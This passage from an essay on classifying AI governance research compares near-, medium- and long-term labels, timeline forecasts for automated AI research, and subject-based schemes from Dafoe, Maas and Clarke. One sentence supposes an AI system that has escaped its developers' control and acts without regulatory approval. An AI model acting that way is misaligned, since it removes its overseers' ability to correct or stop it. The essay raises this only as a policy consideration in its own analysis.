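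AI could cross the boundary in several ways. It could do work similar to an existing actor's, but on a scale that takes power from current decision-makers or transforms their relationships. It could also take deliberate control of something that no single actor controls now, such as prices, which emerge from the choices of many buyers and sellers. Or it could do things that nobody does at all today.

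Human control separates the medium term from the long term. Medium-term AI is not "self-directed or independently volitional", and people still control its development and deployment to a substantial degree. Parson and colleagues acknowledged that how much control people have in practice may be ambiguous in particular cases.

Baum had doubts about both boundaries. Near-term AI arguably already operates on a large scale, so scale may not separate it from medium-term AI. Parson (2020), in *Max*, partly avoids this problem by describing the difference as "scope of control". A spam filter with a billion users operates on a large scale, but it makes a decision that each email provider already makes. Baum's other doubt, which is harder to answer, is that very advanced AI would not necessarily escape human control. Much of the writing about such AI discusses how to keep control of it. If people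 kept control, even a superintelligent system would count as medium-term on this definition.

### Running an economy and running a city's traffic

Parson and colleagues listed AI that coordinates economic activity on a larger scale than a firm as one medium-term possibility. Parson later developed this into a thought experiment about Max, an AI system that runs the economy. The thought experiment revives a twentieth-century debate about central planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that planners could never gather and process the information that market prices carry, while Oskar Lange thought that advances in computing had made the problem manageable. Parson assumes that Max has all the computing power it needs. In this scenario, people still work and choose what to buy, goods are still scarce, and firms still exist. Max operates mainly in the dealings between firms and between firms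 and consumers.

In the simplest version, Max tells each firm what inputs it will get and what it must produce. Parson argues that this would fail however fast the computer was, because managers would still have information that Max lacked and could use it to cut quality, skim off supplies or mistreat workers. In another version, Max sets every price, which gives managers a reason to find cheaper inputs and improve their products. But Max would need much of the data that markets already generate, and most of its prices would end up close to market prices.

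Parson prefers a version in which buyers and sellers agree on a price and Max then adds a tax or subsidy to correct for effects on everyone else. If the agreed price is p and the sale imposes a cost e on other people, the buyer pays

p + e.

A $10 delivery that causes $2 of harm through air pollution would cost $12. If the sale benefits other people, e is negative and the buyer pays less. Governments already tax some harmful goods this way, but Max would do it for every transaction in the economy.

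This version meets both conditions for the medium term. No existing actor adjusts all prices towards a single goal, and people could still decide what the goal is. Parson says that such a system would not require general or superintelligent AI, but this is hard to judge because the thought experiment assumes unlimited computing power. It illustrates what medium-term AI might do without showing that AI below human level could do it. Parson also notes that some large companies and networks of firms already run "islands of planning", where algorithms direct activity in place of market prices. These islands serve private goals, and there is no obvious size at which one becomes a medium-term system.

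A working group at the 2019 meeting organised by Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte examined a more modest example, city traffic. A navigation app is designed to minimise one driver's travel time. When many drivers follow the same advice, they fill residential side streets, an outcome nobody chose. The group considered what would happen if separate apps grew into a single system for a whole city, covering traffic signals, private cars, driverless vehicles and public transport. Its designers would have to decide how to weigh speed against safety and quiet streets, and who gets priority. They might also have to consider traffic fines, because some local governments depend on the revenue.

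The app is near-term on Parson and colleagues' definition because a company is selling a service to drivers. The city-wide system would be medium-term because it would combine decisions that drivers, planners and police now make separately. This change could come mainly from linking existing systems and giving them authority, with little improvement in the underlying AI.

### Baum's medium-term hypothesis

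Baum defined the medium term by its technology, as everything between near-term AI (feasible without a major research breakthrough) and long-term AI (at least human-level general intelligence). One example is a weapon that can reliably tell soldiers from civilians, a task Baum thought was beyond near-term AI.

The medium-term AI hypothesis is that some intermediate period matters from the perspectives of both presentists and futurists. In its empirical form, the hypothesis is that people in both groups already consider the period important, or would if they thought about it. In its normative form, it is that their values imply the period is important, whether or not they notice. Baum thought the empirical form mattered more for bringing the two groups together, but left it to later research and mainly examined the normative form.

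The argument is that presentists have a reason to care about medium-term AI if it raises the problems they already work on, and futurists do if it shapes the AI that follows. Autonomous weapons, for example, would raise the existing question of whom a machine may attack, and could also feed an arms race towards more advanced AI.

Without enough continuity, the medium term could be a "dead zone", too opaque to interest presentists and too insignificant to interest futurists. Baum illustrated this with curves of presentist interest falling and futurist interest rising over time, drawn as roughly exponential for no particular reason. Writing the curves out shows why the length of the medium term matters. Suppose long-term AI arrives in T years, and let each side's interest in AI t years from now be

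P(t) = e^(−t/a) for presentists and F(t) = e^(−(T−t)/b) for futurists,

where larger values of a and b mean that interest extends further from the present and from the arrival of long-term AI. If a period counts as important when interest is at least θ, presentists care about the first a·ln(1/θ) years and futurists about the last b·ln(1/θ). These periods overlap only if

T ≤ (a + b) · ln(1/θ).

If a and b are both 10 years and θ is 0.25, for example, a dead zone appears once T exceeds about 28 years. Whatever the values, a longer wait makes a dead zone more likely. Baum gave the extreme case of AGI arriving in 500 years, which would be unlikely to interest presentists. An exception is possible if AI needs just one more breakthrough and that breakthrough takes decades. Techniques and social problems might change little in the meantime, so presentist interest would last much longer.

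Futurists may also have reason to care about the medium term apart from its influence on AGI. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, note that some researchers think AI considerably below human level could already cause a catastrophe, which would make its medium-term effects especially important. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, adopt Baum's definitions and argue that AI can add to existential risk without being its direct source. For example, a race between states to develop AI could make war more likely and cooperation on other dangers harder. They describe plausible routes to catastrophe but do not estimate their probability.

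There is less evidence about what presentists think. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), which surveyed experts on European AI policy over several rounds, reports that multiple respondents were more concerned about near- to mid-term social risks than about long-term existential risk. This is only weak support for the empirical form, because the answers do not separate the near term from the medium term. People can also agree that a period is important without working on it themselves. AlgorithmWatch, for example, says it is concerned about mid-term risks but focuses its own work on challenges in the present or near future.

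### Baum's four test areas

Baum looked for continuity in four areas and found strong support for the hypothesis in one, governance institutions, which can last a long time. The UN Security Council has had the same five permanent members since the Second World War, even though they no longer match the balance of power, because changing them would need a consensus that is very hard to reach. Canada and France had recently proposed an international body on AI, modelled on the climate panel founded in 1988. Its documents covered near-term and medium-term issues such as privacy and the future of work, but Baum thought it could last long enough to deal with AGI if people interested in AGI took part. The argument is reasonable, but Baum's examples are institutions that survived, and a fair estimate of how long a new body will last would also have to include those that closed or lost influence.

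The result for collective action was unclear. AI developers may all be better off if everyone is careful, while each gains by cutting corners to get ahead. Baum considered three remedies:

- **Government regulation:** States were very unlikely to give up enough sovereignty for an intrusive global regime, and even a modest treaty might be asking too much. National rules would probably play only a partial role.
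- **Private ownership:** The owner of a resource can restrict access to it, but this is difficult with software. Chip manufacturers could demand cooperation from AI developers, but most of the benefits would go to other people, so they have little incentive.
- **Self-organisation:** Developers had begun to cooperate through bodies such as the Partnership on AI, which were too young to judge.

All three could extend from the near term into the medium term, but Baum could not say whether they would. The doubts about treaties also apply to question C, because states would have to agree to a limit on training before anyone could verify it.

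The future of corporate AGI development was also unclear. It depended on whether research towards AGI would also make money in the short term, which Baum called "AGI profit–R&D synergy". If it did, companies would have a financial reason to continue even against the public interest, and might try to cast doubt on the risks, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies had done. Baum left the likelihood of this synergy to future research.

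Evidence since then makes it more plausible. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Almost all of them run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these companies' most advanced research already supports commercial products. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, Lazar (2025) expects that transformative AI will most likely come from the companies now at the frontier and have an architecture similar to that of existing systems. If so, today's profits are helping to pay for the development of AGI, though the synergy is weaker if AGI requires a very different approach.

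Baum found some support for the hypothesis in the fourth area, the military. Armed forces plan decades ahead, and the US Department of Defense had already commissioned a report that covered AGI. Military planners also worry about reliability and unintended consequences, so they could argue for caution. However, Baum thought this caution depended on peace. The United States, for example, opposed unrestricted submarine warfare until the attack on Pearl Harbor, then immediately changed its position. It was also unclear whether armed forces would be important developers of AGI, since the military-funded projects Baum found were mostly academic groups and none looked like a major strategic programme.

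### AI agents as a test case

Among products now in use, AI agents are the most obvious candidates for medium-term AI. Staufer and colleagues described the state of 30 agents at the end of 2025, using public documents and correspondence with developers. To be included, an agent had to pursue high-level goals, choose its own tools and adapt to new tasks.

Most of these agents stay within the decisions of existing actors. Their developers advertise them for gathering information, automating work in departments such as sales and personnel, and doing online tasks such as booking and filling in forms. A company that uses an agent to answer customers still makes its own decisions about them. Six of the 30 agents, all products for businesses, support a shared protocol for communicating with other agents. Agents from different firms could eventually use such a protocol to coordinate a whole market,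 but support for it doesn't show that this is happening.

The index might also miss the systems most likely to have crossed the boundary. It excludes companies' internal tools and agents for a single field, so it would not include an algorithm that coordinates suppliers across an industry, as in Parson's islands of planning.

The agents meet the condition of human control, though some only loosely. People or companies choose their tasks and permissions, and 20 of the 30 have a documented way to pause or stop them. Some tools ask for approval before they edit files or make payments. Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, gives users little chance to intervene once it starts. Several business agents start work automatically when an email arrives or a database changes, and four of the 30 run autonomously with no documented way to stop them. An unwatched agent is still under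 human control in Parson and colleagues' sense if someone decided to deploy it and can withdraw it, but that control is of little use during a task that takes seconds.

Under Baum's definitions, the agents are near-term because they already exist, but in 2020 they were probably medium-term. Lazar recalls that as late as mid-2022 people commonly described AI as a patchwork of narrow skills, and that many thought real competence with language would require AGI. Two years earlier, it would have been hard to claim that there was a clear path to building general-purpose agents. Baum expected the categories to shift in this way over time.

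The index includes no test of whether any agent has human-level general intelligence. An agent with that level of intelligence would be near-term because it exists and long-term because of its capability, leaving no medium term between the two.

### A kind of problem or a stretch of time

Definitions of the medium term differ. The University of Cambridge article defines it as the period 5 to 15 years ahead, and calls this a "sweet spot" because the effects are close enough to current trends for people to prepare but far enough away that they are not yet entrenched. Under this definition, every problem leaves the medium term as the years pass. Baum instead defines the medium term as a stage of technical progress, which a problem leaves when someone builds the AI in question.

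Lazar proposes another alternative, a "technological horizon" that covers whatever people can reasonably understand from what they know about present AI and society. The horizon is a limit on useful research, and Lazar thinks transformative AI may well fall inside it. A researcher who accepted that could study much of the "long term" with the same methods as the medium term.

Parson and colleagues come closest to describing a kind of problem. When AI takes over something that used to result from many separate choices, people have to decide what goal it should serve and who answers for the result. Those questions arise for a city's traffic as well as for an economy, and they would be the same in 2030 or 2060. But their definition still refers to time, because it compares AI with "presently identified" actors and decisions. Once a city has had an AI traffic authority for ten years, that authority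 is an existing actor. To keep the category stable, a researcher would have to name a baseline, such as who made which decisions in 2019.

Even with a fixed baseline, the medium-term category doesn't solve the difficulty with question B. An employer who scores job applicants is an existing actor making an existing decision, so the practice remains near-term however long its effects last. It would become medium-term if employers, lenders and police all relied on one system whose scores followed people from place to place, because no single actor now decides a person's prospects as a whole. The two definitions differ on question D. Baum classifies AI that outperforms every human expert as long-term, but Parson and colleagues classify it as medium-term as long as people control it.

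## What happens to the labels when advanced AI is expected soon

Categories defined by comparison with the present, such as the medium term, need redrawing as AI improves. If advanced AI were forty years away, redrawing them once a decade might be enough. But in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. If they are right, a paper could change category during peer review, depending on what the label measures.

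### Calendar, relative and capability-based labels

"Long-term" can refer to a fixed date, to a distance from the date of writing, or to a level of AI capability. Suppose a researcher writing in year w expects an issue to arise in year t, and the issue requires AI of capability c. With cutoffs chosen for illustration, the issue is long-term if:

- **Calendar:** t > 2035.
- **Relative:** t − w > 10.
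- **Capability:** c ≥ c*, where c* is a stated threshold, such as outperforming human experts at every task.

The calendar and relative rules both use the forecast t, so an issue's label under either can change when forecasts change. The relative rule also uses w, so an issue can stop being long-term just because years pass. Under that rule, someone who expected an issue in 2034 would have called it long-term in 2017, when it was 17 years off, but near-term in 2026, when it is 8 years off. Under the calendar rule, it is near-term in both years. The capability rule uses neither t nor w, so the label changes only if people revise their view of what the issue requires. But Brundage's comparison with AI "today" makes c* itself depend on the year of writing.

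Capability thresholds also become harder to identify as AI approaches them. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can see the cloud clearly and plan for poor visibility, but once they are inside it they can't say when they entered. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that current systems already count as AGI. He would set the bar higher but thinks the point is debatable. A researcher who now files papers under "issues that require AGI" therefore has to say which definition of AGI they are using.

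### Questions C and D in 2017 and 2026

In 2017, the automation of AI research was a typical long-term issue. Brundage asked what would happen if AI could propose experiments in various fields, including AI development. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) called for strict controls on self-improving AI under the heading "Longer-term Issues".

The label "long-term" fitted the forecasts of the time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, or by the early 2060s. Asian respondents expected this in 30 years and North Americans in 74, both far beyond a ten-year cutoff. However, the label did not reflect the 10% chance that the same forecast gave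 to this happening within nine years.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, though they disagreed about when it would happen. A little over a year later, Lifland and colleagues expected this automation in 2027. The issue has become near-term under both the relative and calendar rules. It still requires AI that can replace the best human researchers, so a label based on that capability hasn't changed.

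Question D, on control of superhuman AI, was also on the Asilomar list. Under the last of the longer-term principles, superintelligence should benefit all humanity instead of one state or organisation. Question C was less developed. Brundage asked which agreements about deploying powerful AI would be enforceable, but didn't mention a limit on training. Now Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would need a way to check compliance.

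The table below uses the 2017 survey's midpoint as the earlier date for both questions. The later date for D depends on the forecaster. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who took part in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

| Meaning of "long-term" | C in 2017 | C in 2026 | D in 2017 | D in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
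| Calendar: after 2035 | Long-term | Near-term | Long-term | Near-term for Lifland and colleagues, long-term for Erdil |
| Relative: more than ten years off | Long-term | Near-term | Long-term | Near-term for Lifland and colleagues, long-term for Erdil |
| Capability: AI beyond experts at every task | Long-term by purpose, near-term by object | Unchanged | Long-term | Unchanged |

The calendar and relative rules give the same label here because the forecasts moved by decades, which matters far more than the nine years that passed. C is near-term in 2026 whichever forecast about D is right, because people who want a limit want it in place before the AI that worries them exists. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but inspectors would also need working methods before any later pause.

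Forecasting terms have shifted in the same way, as Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described in *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought advanced AI might be 10 or 20 years away, and people with "long timelines" saw no sign that it would arrive within 30. The second group wanted to work on present problems such as bias and surveillance, and either left AGI for later or dismissed it as science fiction. Ord points out that many defenders of long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to be the short view. A literature search for "short timelines" will therefore find people whose forecasts differ by more than a decade.

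The shift is also uneven across professions. A reader of Toner's essay replied that a room full of computational physicists had recently laughed at the suggestion that AI might soon replace them. Readers like those physicists learn little from a relative label unless its author states the forecast behind it.

### The disagreement over pace

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, use two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028.

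The biggest single reason Lifland and colleagues give is a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4%.

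They then projected forward in several ways. One extends recent gains in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, in a straight line. This gives SAR by the end of 2027 even if progress doesn't accelerate further. Another extends people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and gives mid-2028. A fuller model, in which each improvement helps produce the next, gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to cases that match the 1.7 figure. These dates are close together but not independent, because the METR report influenced much of the analysis. METR also said that a true rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one would not surprise it, and a figure near 1.3 would weaken the case for 2027 considerably.

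The group's forecasts had already moved in both directions within a year. In January, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had just pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes in August. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, quotes Lifland as saying in November that his median for SAR had fallen from about 2030 to 2027. A library that filed papers by Lifland's forecasts, with a three-year cutoff, would have had to move its whole collection on automated AI research from long-term to near-term.

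Erdil accepts that AI is improving quickly but doubts the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, with each gain helping it find the next. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. For 2027, Erdil predicts striking advances that still fall well short of replacing every expert, such as AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

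The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that two years of progress would soon match everything achieved between 2018 and 2024. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record, gave 8%. Both groups were forecasting a tripling of the earlier pace, and did so before METR estimated that one company had doubled its own pace. Zvi puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks a plan should work whether or not it arrives then. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo also agree that society needs a workable plan either way. The gap between their probabilities affects the choice of a single label for question D more than it affects the case for studying the question now.

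### A chart with no time axis

Zvi notes that people who discuss timelines may be counting the years until AI has some capability, until it affects the physical world, or until humans can no longer change the outcome. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, similarly distinguish capability, deployment and the transformation of society. Their main example is a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for full automation of labour. This 69-year gap was down from 104 years in the survey a year earlier. Some of the gap may come from how people answer surveys, but wording alone shifts estimates by only 10 to 15 years, far too little to explain all of it.

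In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) build a classification around this gap. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Their chart places views by how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society (vertical axis) and "downstream bottlenecks" such as regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia (horizontal axis).

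The top left quadrant contains technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies here, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. The bottom right contains people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and often work to limit the adoption of AI. The bottom left would contain views that take neither the technology nor the bottlenecks seriously. The top right is the "missing" quadrant, where Kapoor and colleagues place STABL, their new research organisation. They say STABL is not alone there, but that this quadrant has had less thought than the others.

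Medicine is their main example. A determinist might expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Someone in the bottom right might reply that clinical trials take years no matter how fast AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept the reply and ask how to make testing faster and more efficient, for instance by doing some of it on computers.

A time axis would not show these differences, because two people who both expect SAR in 2027 can belong on opposite sides of the chart if one thinks hospitals and courts will take decades to adapt. The chart also sorts assumptions, as Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested, so the same research question can appear in more than one quadrant. On question C, a determinist might study how to detect hidden training because they see slowing the technology as the main defence, while someone in the top right might study which institution could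 run the inspections and keep states' trust.

The chart is less useful for classifying papers. It has no rule for how much attention to bottlenecks counts as taking them seriously, and its axes are not fully independent. A determinist who believes that superintelligence could overcome any institutional obstacle has a reason to spend little time on those obstacles. The disagreement is then about what superintelligence could do, and saying that the determinist fails to take bottlenecks seriously assumes that this belief is wrong.

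The argument about bottlenecks is also stronger for AI's benefits than for some of its dangers. A regulator can delay a new drug, but an AI system that has escaped its developers' control can act without regulatory approval. Kapoor and colleagues partly address this by calling for a range of defences, with resilience the most neglected, and by testing whether AI can automate AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by leading AI agents. This is evidence against full automation at the time of the tests, but it is compatible with METR's estimate, because AI could double a company's pace while people still choose the research direction.

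### Laws that outlast the technology

People who agree on a date may still mean different things by "AI". Dean Ball makes this point in *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. Some people in AI policy expect systems that can do all human cognitive work without supervision. Others think this is impossible or decline to consider it, and use "AI" to mean "really good LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind chatbots). Both groups are optimistic about the technology, but a rule that seems sensible for one kind of system may be pointless or dangerous for the other.

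Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* separates its categories of AI systems by two abilities: acting sensibly towards a goal over long periods, and learning from experience in a lasting way. The labels are therefore based on capability. Ball guessed in September 2025 that systems with both abilities would first appear between 2029 and 2035, but someone with a different forecast could still use the same criteria.

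Laws complicate every kind of label because they usually last longer than the conditions that prompted them. Ball is confident that the vast majority of current American statutes will still be in force in 2030. Suppose a legislature passes a law in 2026 on question A, about chatbots that harm children. The issue is near-term under all three rules, but if Lifland and colleagues are right, the law could soon apply to systems better than any human expert. The law would stay the same while the software changed, the reverse of Baum's bomber example.

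Ball's example is SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models. It would have determined which models it covered by how much computing was used to train them. According to Ball, those thresholds were out of date before the governor vetoed the bill. States that agreed to a fixed limit on training under question C would face the same problem.

Ball opposed SB 1047 but promised to reconsider if models became able to reflect on their reasoning and correct their own mistakes. Ball concluded that OpenAI's o1 model could do this, and a year later supported a successor bill, SB 53. Sarma and colleagues recommend similar triggers for governments. Governments would reconsider plans that assume a long wait if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it automated more than half of AI research. Such triggers don't require an accurate forecast,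 but they must leave enough time to act. Legislatures often take years to pass a law, so a trigger that comes a few months before SAR may be too late.

### Which distinctions hold up

If the forecast for 2027 is right, time horizon stops being a useful way to sort AI policy research. Questions A, C and D would all need answers within a couple of years, and Toner's "later" bucket would be nearly empty. Baum's medium term, which ends with human-level AI, might last only a year or two. Research on existing systems would no longer be more urgent than research on future ones.

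Differences in capability would still matter. A court deciding question A can examine what a chatbot told a child and what the company knew. Question D is about authority over systems that nobody has yet observed, and it would be just as hard to study one year before they arrived as forty years before. The two questions require different evidence, so it is useful to keep them separate even when their deadlines coincide.

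The distinction between immediate and lasting effects also still applies, but question B, on fifty years of algorithmic scoring, becomes harder to answer on its own. If AI can soon do all office work, software that ranks applicants for office jobs may have few people left to rank, and its effects will be hard to separate from those of mass unemployment. A forecast for B would then have to include assumptions about D.

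Erdil's forecast would leave more of the old labels unchanged. Its median is 2040, which puts D fourteen years away and, with a ten-year cutoff, in a different category from A. Ord thinks nobody should choose between such forecasts with confidence, and gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. Even Kokotajlo's forecast from before the November revision left a 24% chance of arrival after January 2037, when the next two presidential terms will have ended. With distributions this wide, labeling D either near-term or long-term ignores a substantial chance that the other label is correct.

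A better entry for question D would record that it requires AI more capable than any human expert and that its effects could be permanent. The expected date would go in a separate field, with the forecaster's name and the month of the forecast. When Lifland and colleagues revised their estimates in November, only that field would have needed to change.

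## Sorting research by subject and by stage of work

An index that keeps forecasts in a separate field still needs main headings, and three schemes offer headings that don't depend on when an issue will arise. Dafoe's 2018 agenda sorts research by subject. Matthijs Maas's 2023 review for LawAI sorts it by what it contributes to solving the problem. Sam Clarke's spectrum sorts work by how close it is to putting a policy into practice.

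All three writers are mainly interested in advanced AI, so the level of capability affects which research they include, but not how they divide it.

### Dafoe's three clusters

Dafoe divides the field into three clusters: the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance. Each brings together problems and approaches that researchers are likely to discuss with one another. Dafoe expects most work to draw on more than one cluster.

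The agenda explains the division by comparing it to building a new city. The technical landscape corresponds to what planners need to know about materials, such as trends in the price and strength of steel. Politics corresponds to their dealings with developers, residents and businesses, who want different things and may harm one another in pursuing them. Ideal governance corresponds to the master plan they need for the best city that infrastructure, laws and norms could produce, which must appeal to enough people that they will agree to build it.

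The technical landscape covers what advanced AI could do, how quickly it might arrive and how hard it would be to make safe. One question is whether progress could be sudden. Dafoe illustrates this with a simple model in which progress depends on the scarcest of several inputs:

progress = min(X, Y, Z)

If Y and Z are already at 1 and X is at 0, progress is 0, and raising X to 1 takes progress straight to 1. Progress could jump like this if someone found an algorithm that could use a large stock of computing power.

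Another question is how much safety adds to the cost of developing a system. Dafoe lists views that range from "easy" (1–10%) through "medium" (10–100%) to "hard or near impossible" (more than 100%). The answer affects the other two clusters. If safety adds little cost and companies gain little by cutting corners, the world may not need radically new institutions.

AI politics covers how firms, governments, researchers and the public compete and cooperate. Dafoe divides it into domestic politics, the international economy and international security. Researchers in this cluster might study whether AI surveillance would make totalitarian governments more durable, whether a few countries will capture most of the profits, or what could start or end a race between states. Dafoe thinks questions about domestic politics are generally less relevant if AGI arrives within ten years.

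Question D comes from the ideal governance cluster. Researchers would look for values that different groups share and design institutions that could resist both a dictator and a tyrannical majority. Dafoe considered this the least developed cluster but saw a practical purpose for it, because people may be able to adopt good rules now, while the stakes are fairly low. For example, they might commit to redistributing wealth before anyone knows who will have it.

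The agenda covers only extreme risks from advanced AI. Dafoe says this does not mean that such risks are likely or the most important. He focuses on risks rather than opportunities partly because risks often need earlier attention and markets are less likely to deal with them. He focuses on extreme risks because he was writing for researchers, officials and donors who prioritize extreme stakes.

This restriction limits which studies of ordinary subjects fit the scheme. Inequality, for instance, has its own heading under domestic politics, but Dafoe includes changes in forms of government because they could affect the future of democracy and the character of the states that shape AI. To fit, a study of pay gaps in one industry would need some link to consequences on that scale.

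The place of AI safety is less clear. Dafoe says in a footnote that safety and governance can serve as categories that don't overlap and together cover all the work needed to build beneficial AI. But the technical landscape, which is part of the governance agenda, includes a chapter on safety. This can be reconciled with the footnote, because the chapter covers only what governance researchers need to know about safety. Testing a new method for keeping AI open to human correction would be safety research, while estimating how much the method would slow a company down in a race would be governance research. Many papers do both, and Dafoe gives no rule for placing them.

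### Maas's three kinds of contribution

In the LawAI review, Maas separates work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options and work that recommends what to do. Work on options covers which actors could shape advanced AI, what levers they have and how other people could influence those actors. Prescriptive work includes arguments about priorities, general advice on writing good rules and proposals for specific laws or institutions.

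Problem-clarifying work is about "strategic parameters", features of the world that determine which responses are suitable. Maas groups these into three types:

- **Technical parameters:** what forms advanced AI could take, when it might arrive, how it could cause harm and how hard it is to make it do what people intend.
- **Deployment parameters:** who is likely to build it, where the researchers and chips are, and how cautious the leading companies will be.
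- **Governance parameters:** what officials and the public think of AI, which laws already apply to it and what stands in the way of better ones.

Other problem-clarifying work approaches the problem indirectly, through theory, models, history or ethics. The historical cases vary widely and include the law of captured ships from the 12th century onwards and the 134 days between NASA's decision to send Apollo 8 to the moon and the launch.

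Maas's technical parameters closely match Dafoe's technical landscape, and his other two types overlap with AI politics. Maas divides the work that Dafoe groups under ideal governance. He puts the principles of good AI governance under problem-clarifying work, with other lessons from ethics and political theory, and proposals for specific international institutions under prescriptive work.

The review includes any work that meets at least one of four criteria:

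- It explicitly deals with governing future advanced AI.
- It deals with governing today's AI, and at least some of its authors are interested in what it implies for future systems.
- It deals with today's AI and probably has no such motive, but it offers lessons that people who work on advanced AI use or could use.
- It deals with other technologies or issues, again without that motive, and offers similar lessons.

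The last two criteria admit work by people who have never thought about advanced AI, or who think it is a distraction. This suits a researcher looking for useful material, because a study of nuclear inspections may be more relevant to question C than many papers with "AI" in the title. But the criteria are hard to apply consistently, because to exclude a paper on today's AI, a coder would have to decide that nobody working on advanced AI could learn anything from it. Maas did not intend to draw a firm boundary or want to police which research belongs to the field.

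### Clarke's spectrum

Clarke arranges work from foundational to applied. Strategy research, at the foundational end, aims to identify good high-level goals. Tactics research looks for plans that would help achieve them. Policy development turns a plan into a recommendation that officials or companies could adopt, advocates try to persuade them to adopt it, and implementation puts it into practice.

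Targeted strategy research answers a question because the answer will help with a larger one. For example, an estimate of how much computing the human brain does could help predict when transformative AI will arrive. If it will arrive soon, slowly training a large field of experts is a less promising goal. Other strategy research is exploratory. Someone might study China's industrial policy because it will probably matter for several strategic questions, without knowing which ones.

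Strategy research can address narrow questions, though it is easily confused with research on broad topics. How a language model's performance changes with its size is a narrow question, but studying it counts as strategy research if the answer affects what people should aim for. Clarke thinks narrow questions are often the better choice, especially for junior researchers.

Tactics research takes a goal as given. If the goal is for AI companies to cooperate on safety, for example, a lawyer might study how they could do so without breaking competition law. Policy development then settles details such as exactly what to request and how to word it. These details can decide whether a policy works, since a subtle loophole can make a regulation useless. Advocates have to work out who should make the request, to whom and when. The people who implement the policy may be civil servants or corporate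 staff, depending on whether it is a government's or a company's.

Clarke treats field-building separately because it doesn't fit on the spectrum. It includes fellowships and courses for newcomers, and research agendas, which make existing researchers more effective. Under this scheme, Dafoe's agenda is largely field-building, because it was meant to introduce researchers to the field's problems rather than to choose among goals.

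### The windfall clause along the spectrum

The windfall clause is a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. According to the reference entry *Windfall clause*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed it and the Centre for the Governance of AI developed it. Clarke uses it as an example of tactics research because it is a plan that serves separate goals. It could reduce economic inequality and weaken companies' incentive to race, since the winner would keep less of the profits.

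O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) wrote the main work on the plan, *The Windfall Clause*. Signing would be voluntary, but the promise would then be legally binding. They suggest counting a company's profits as a windfall if they reach at least 1% of the world's economic output in a year. World output is now well over $100 trillion, so the threshold would be more than $1 trillion.

American company directors have to act in the company's interests, which might seem to rule out such a promise. O’Keefe and colleagues argue that it is legal because it costs little in expectation and could improve relations with employees, customers and governments. If p is the chance of windfall profits, W is their size and s is the share the company would owe, then:

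expected cost = p × s × W

The argument is strongest when p is very small. If investors came to expect windfall profits, the same promise would have a much higher expected cost, and directors would need larger benefits to justify it. Signing is therefore easier for companies to justify legally well before a windfall looks likely, which fits Dafoe's point about making commitments while the stakes are low.

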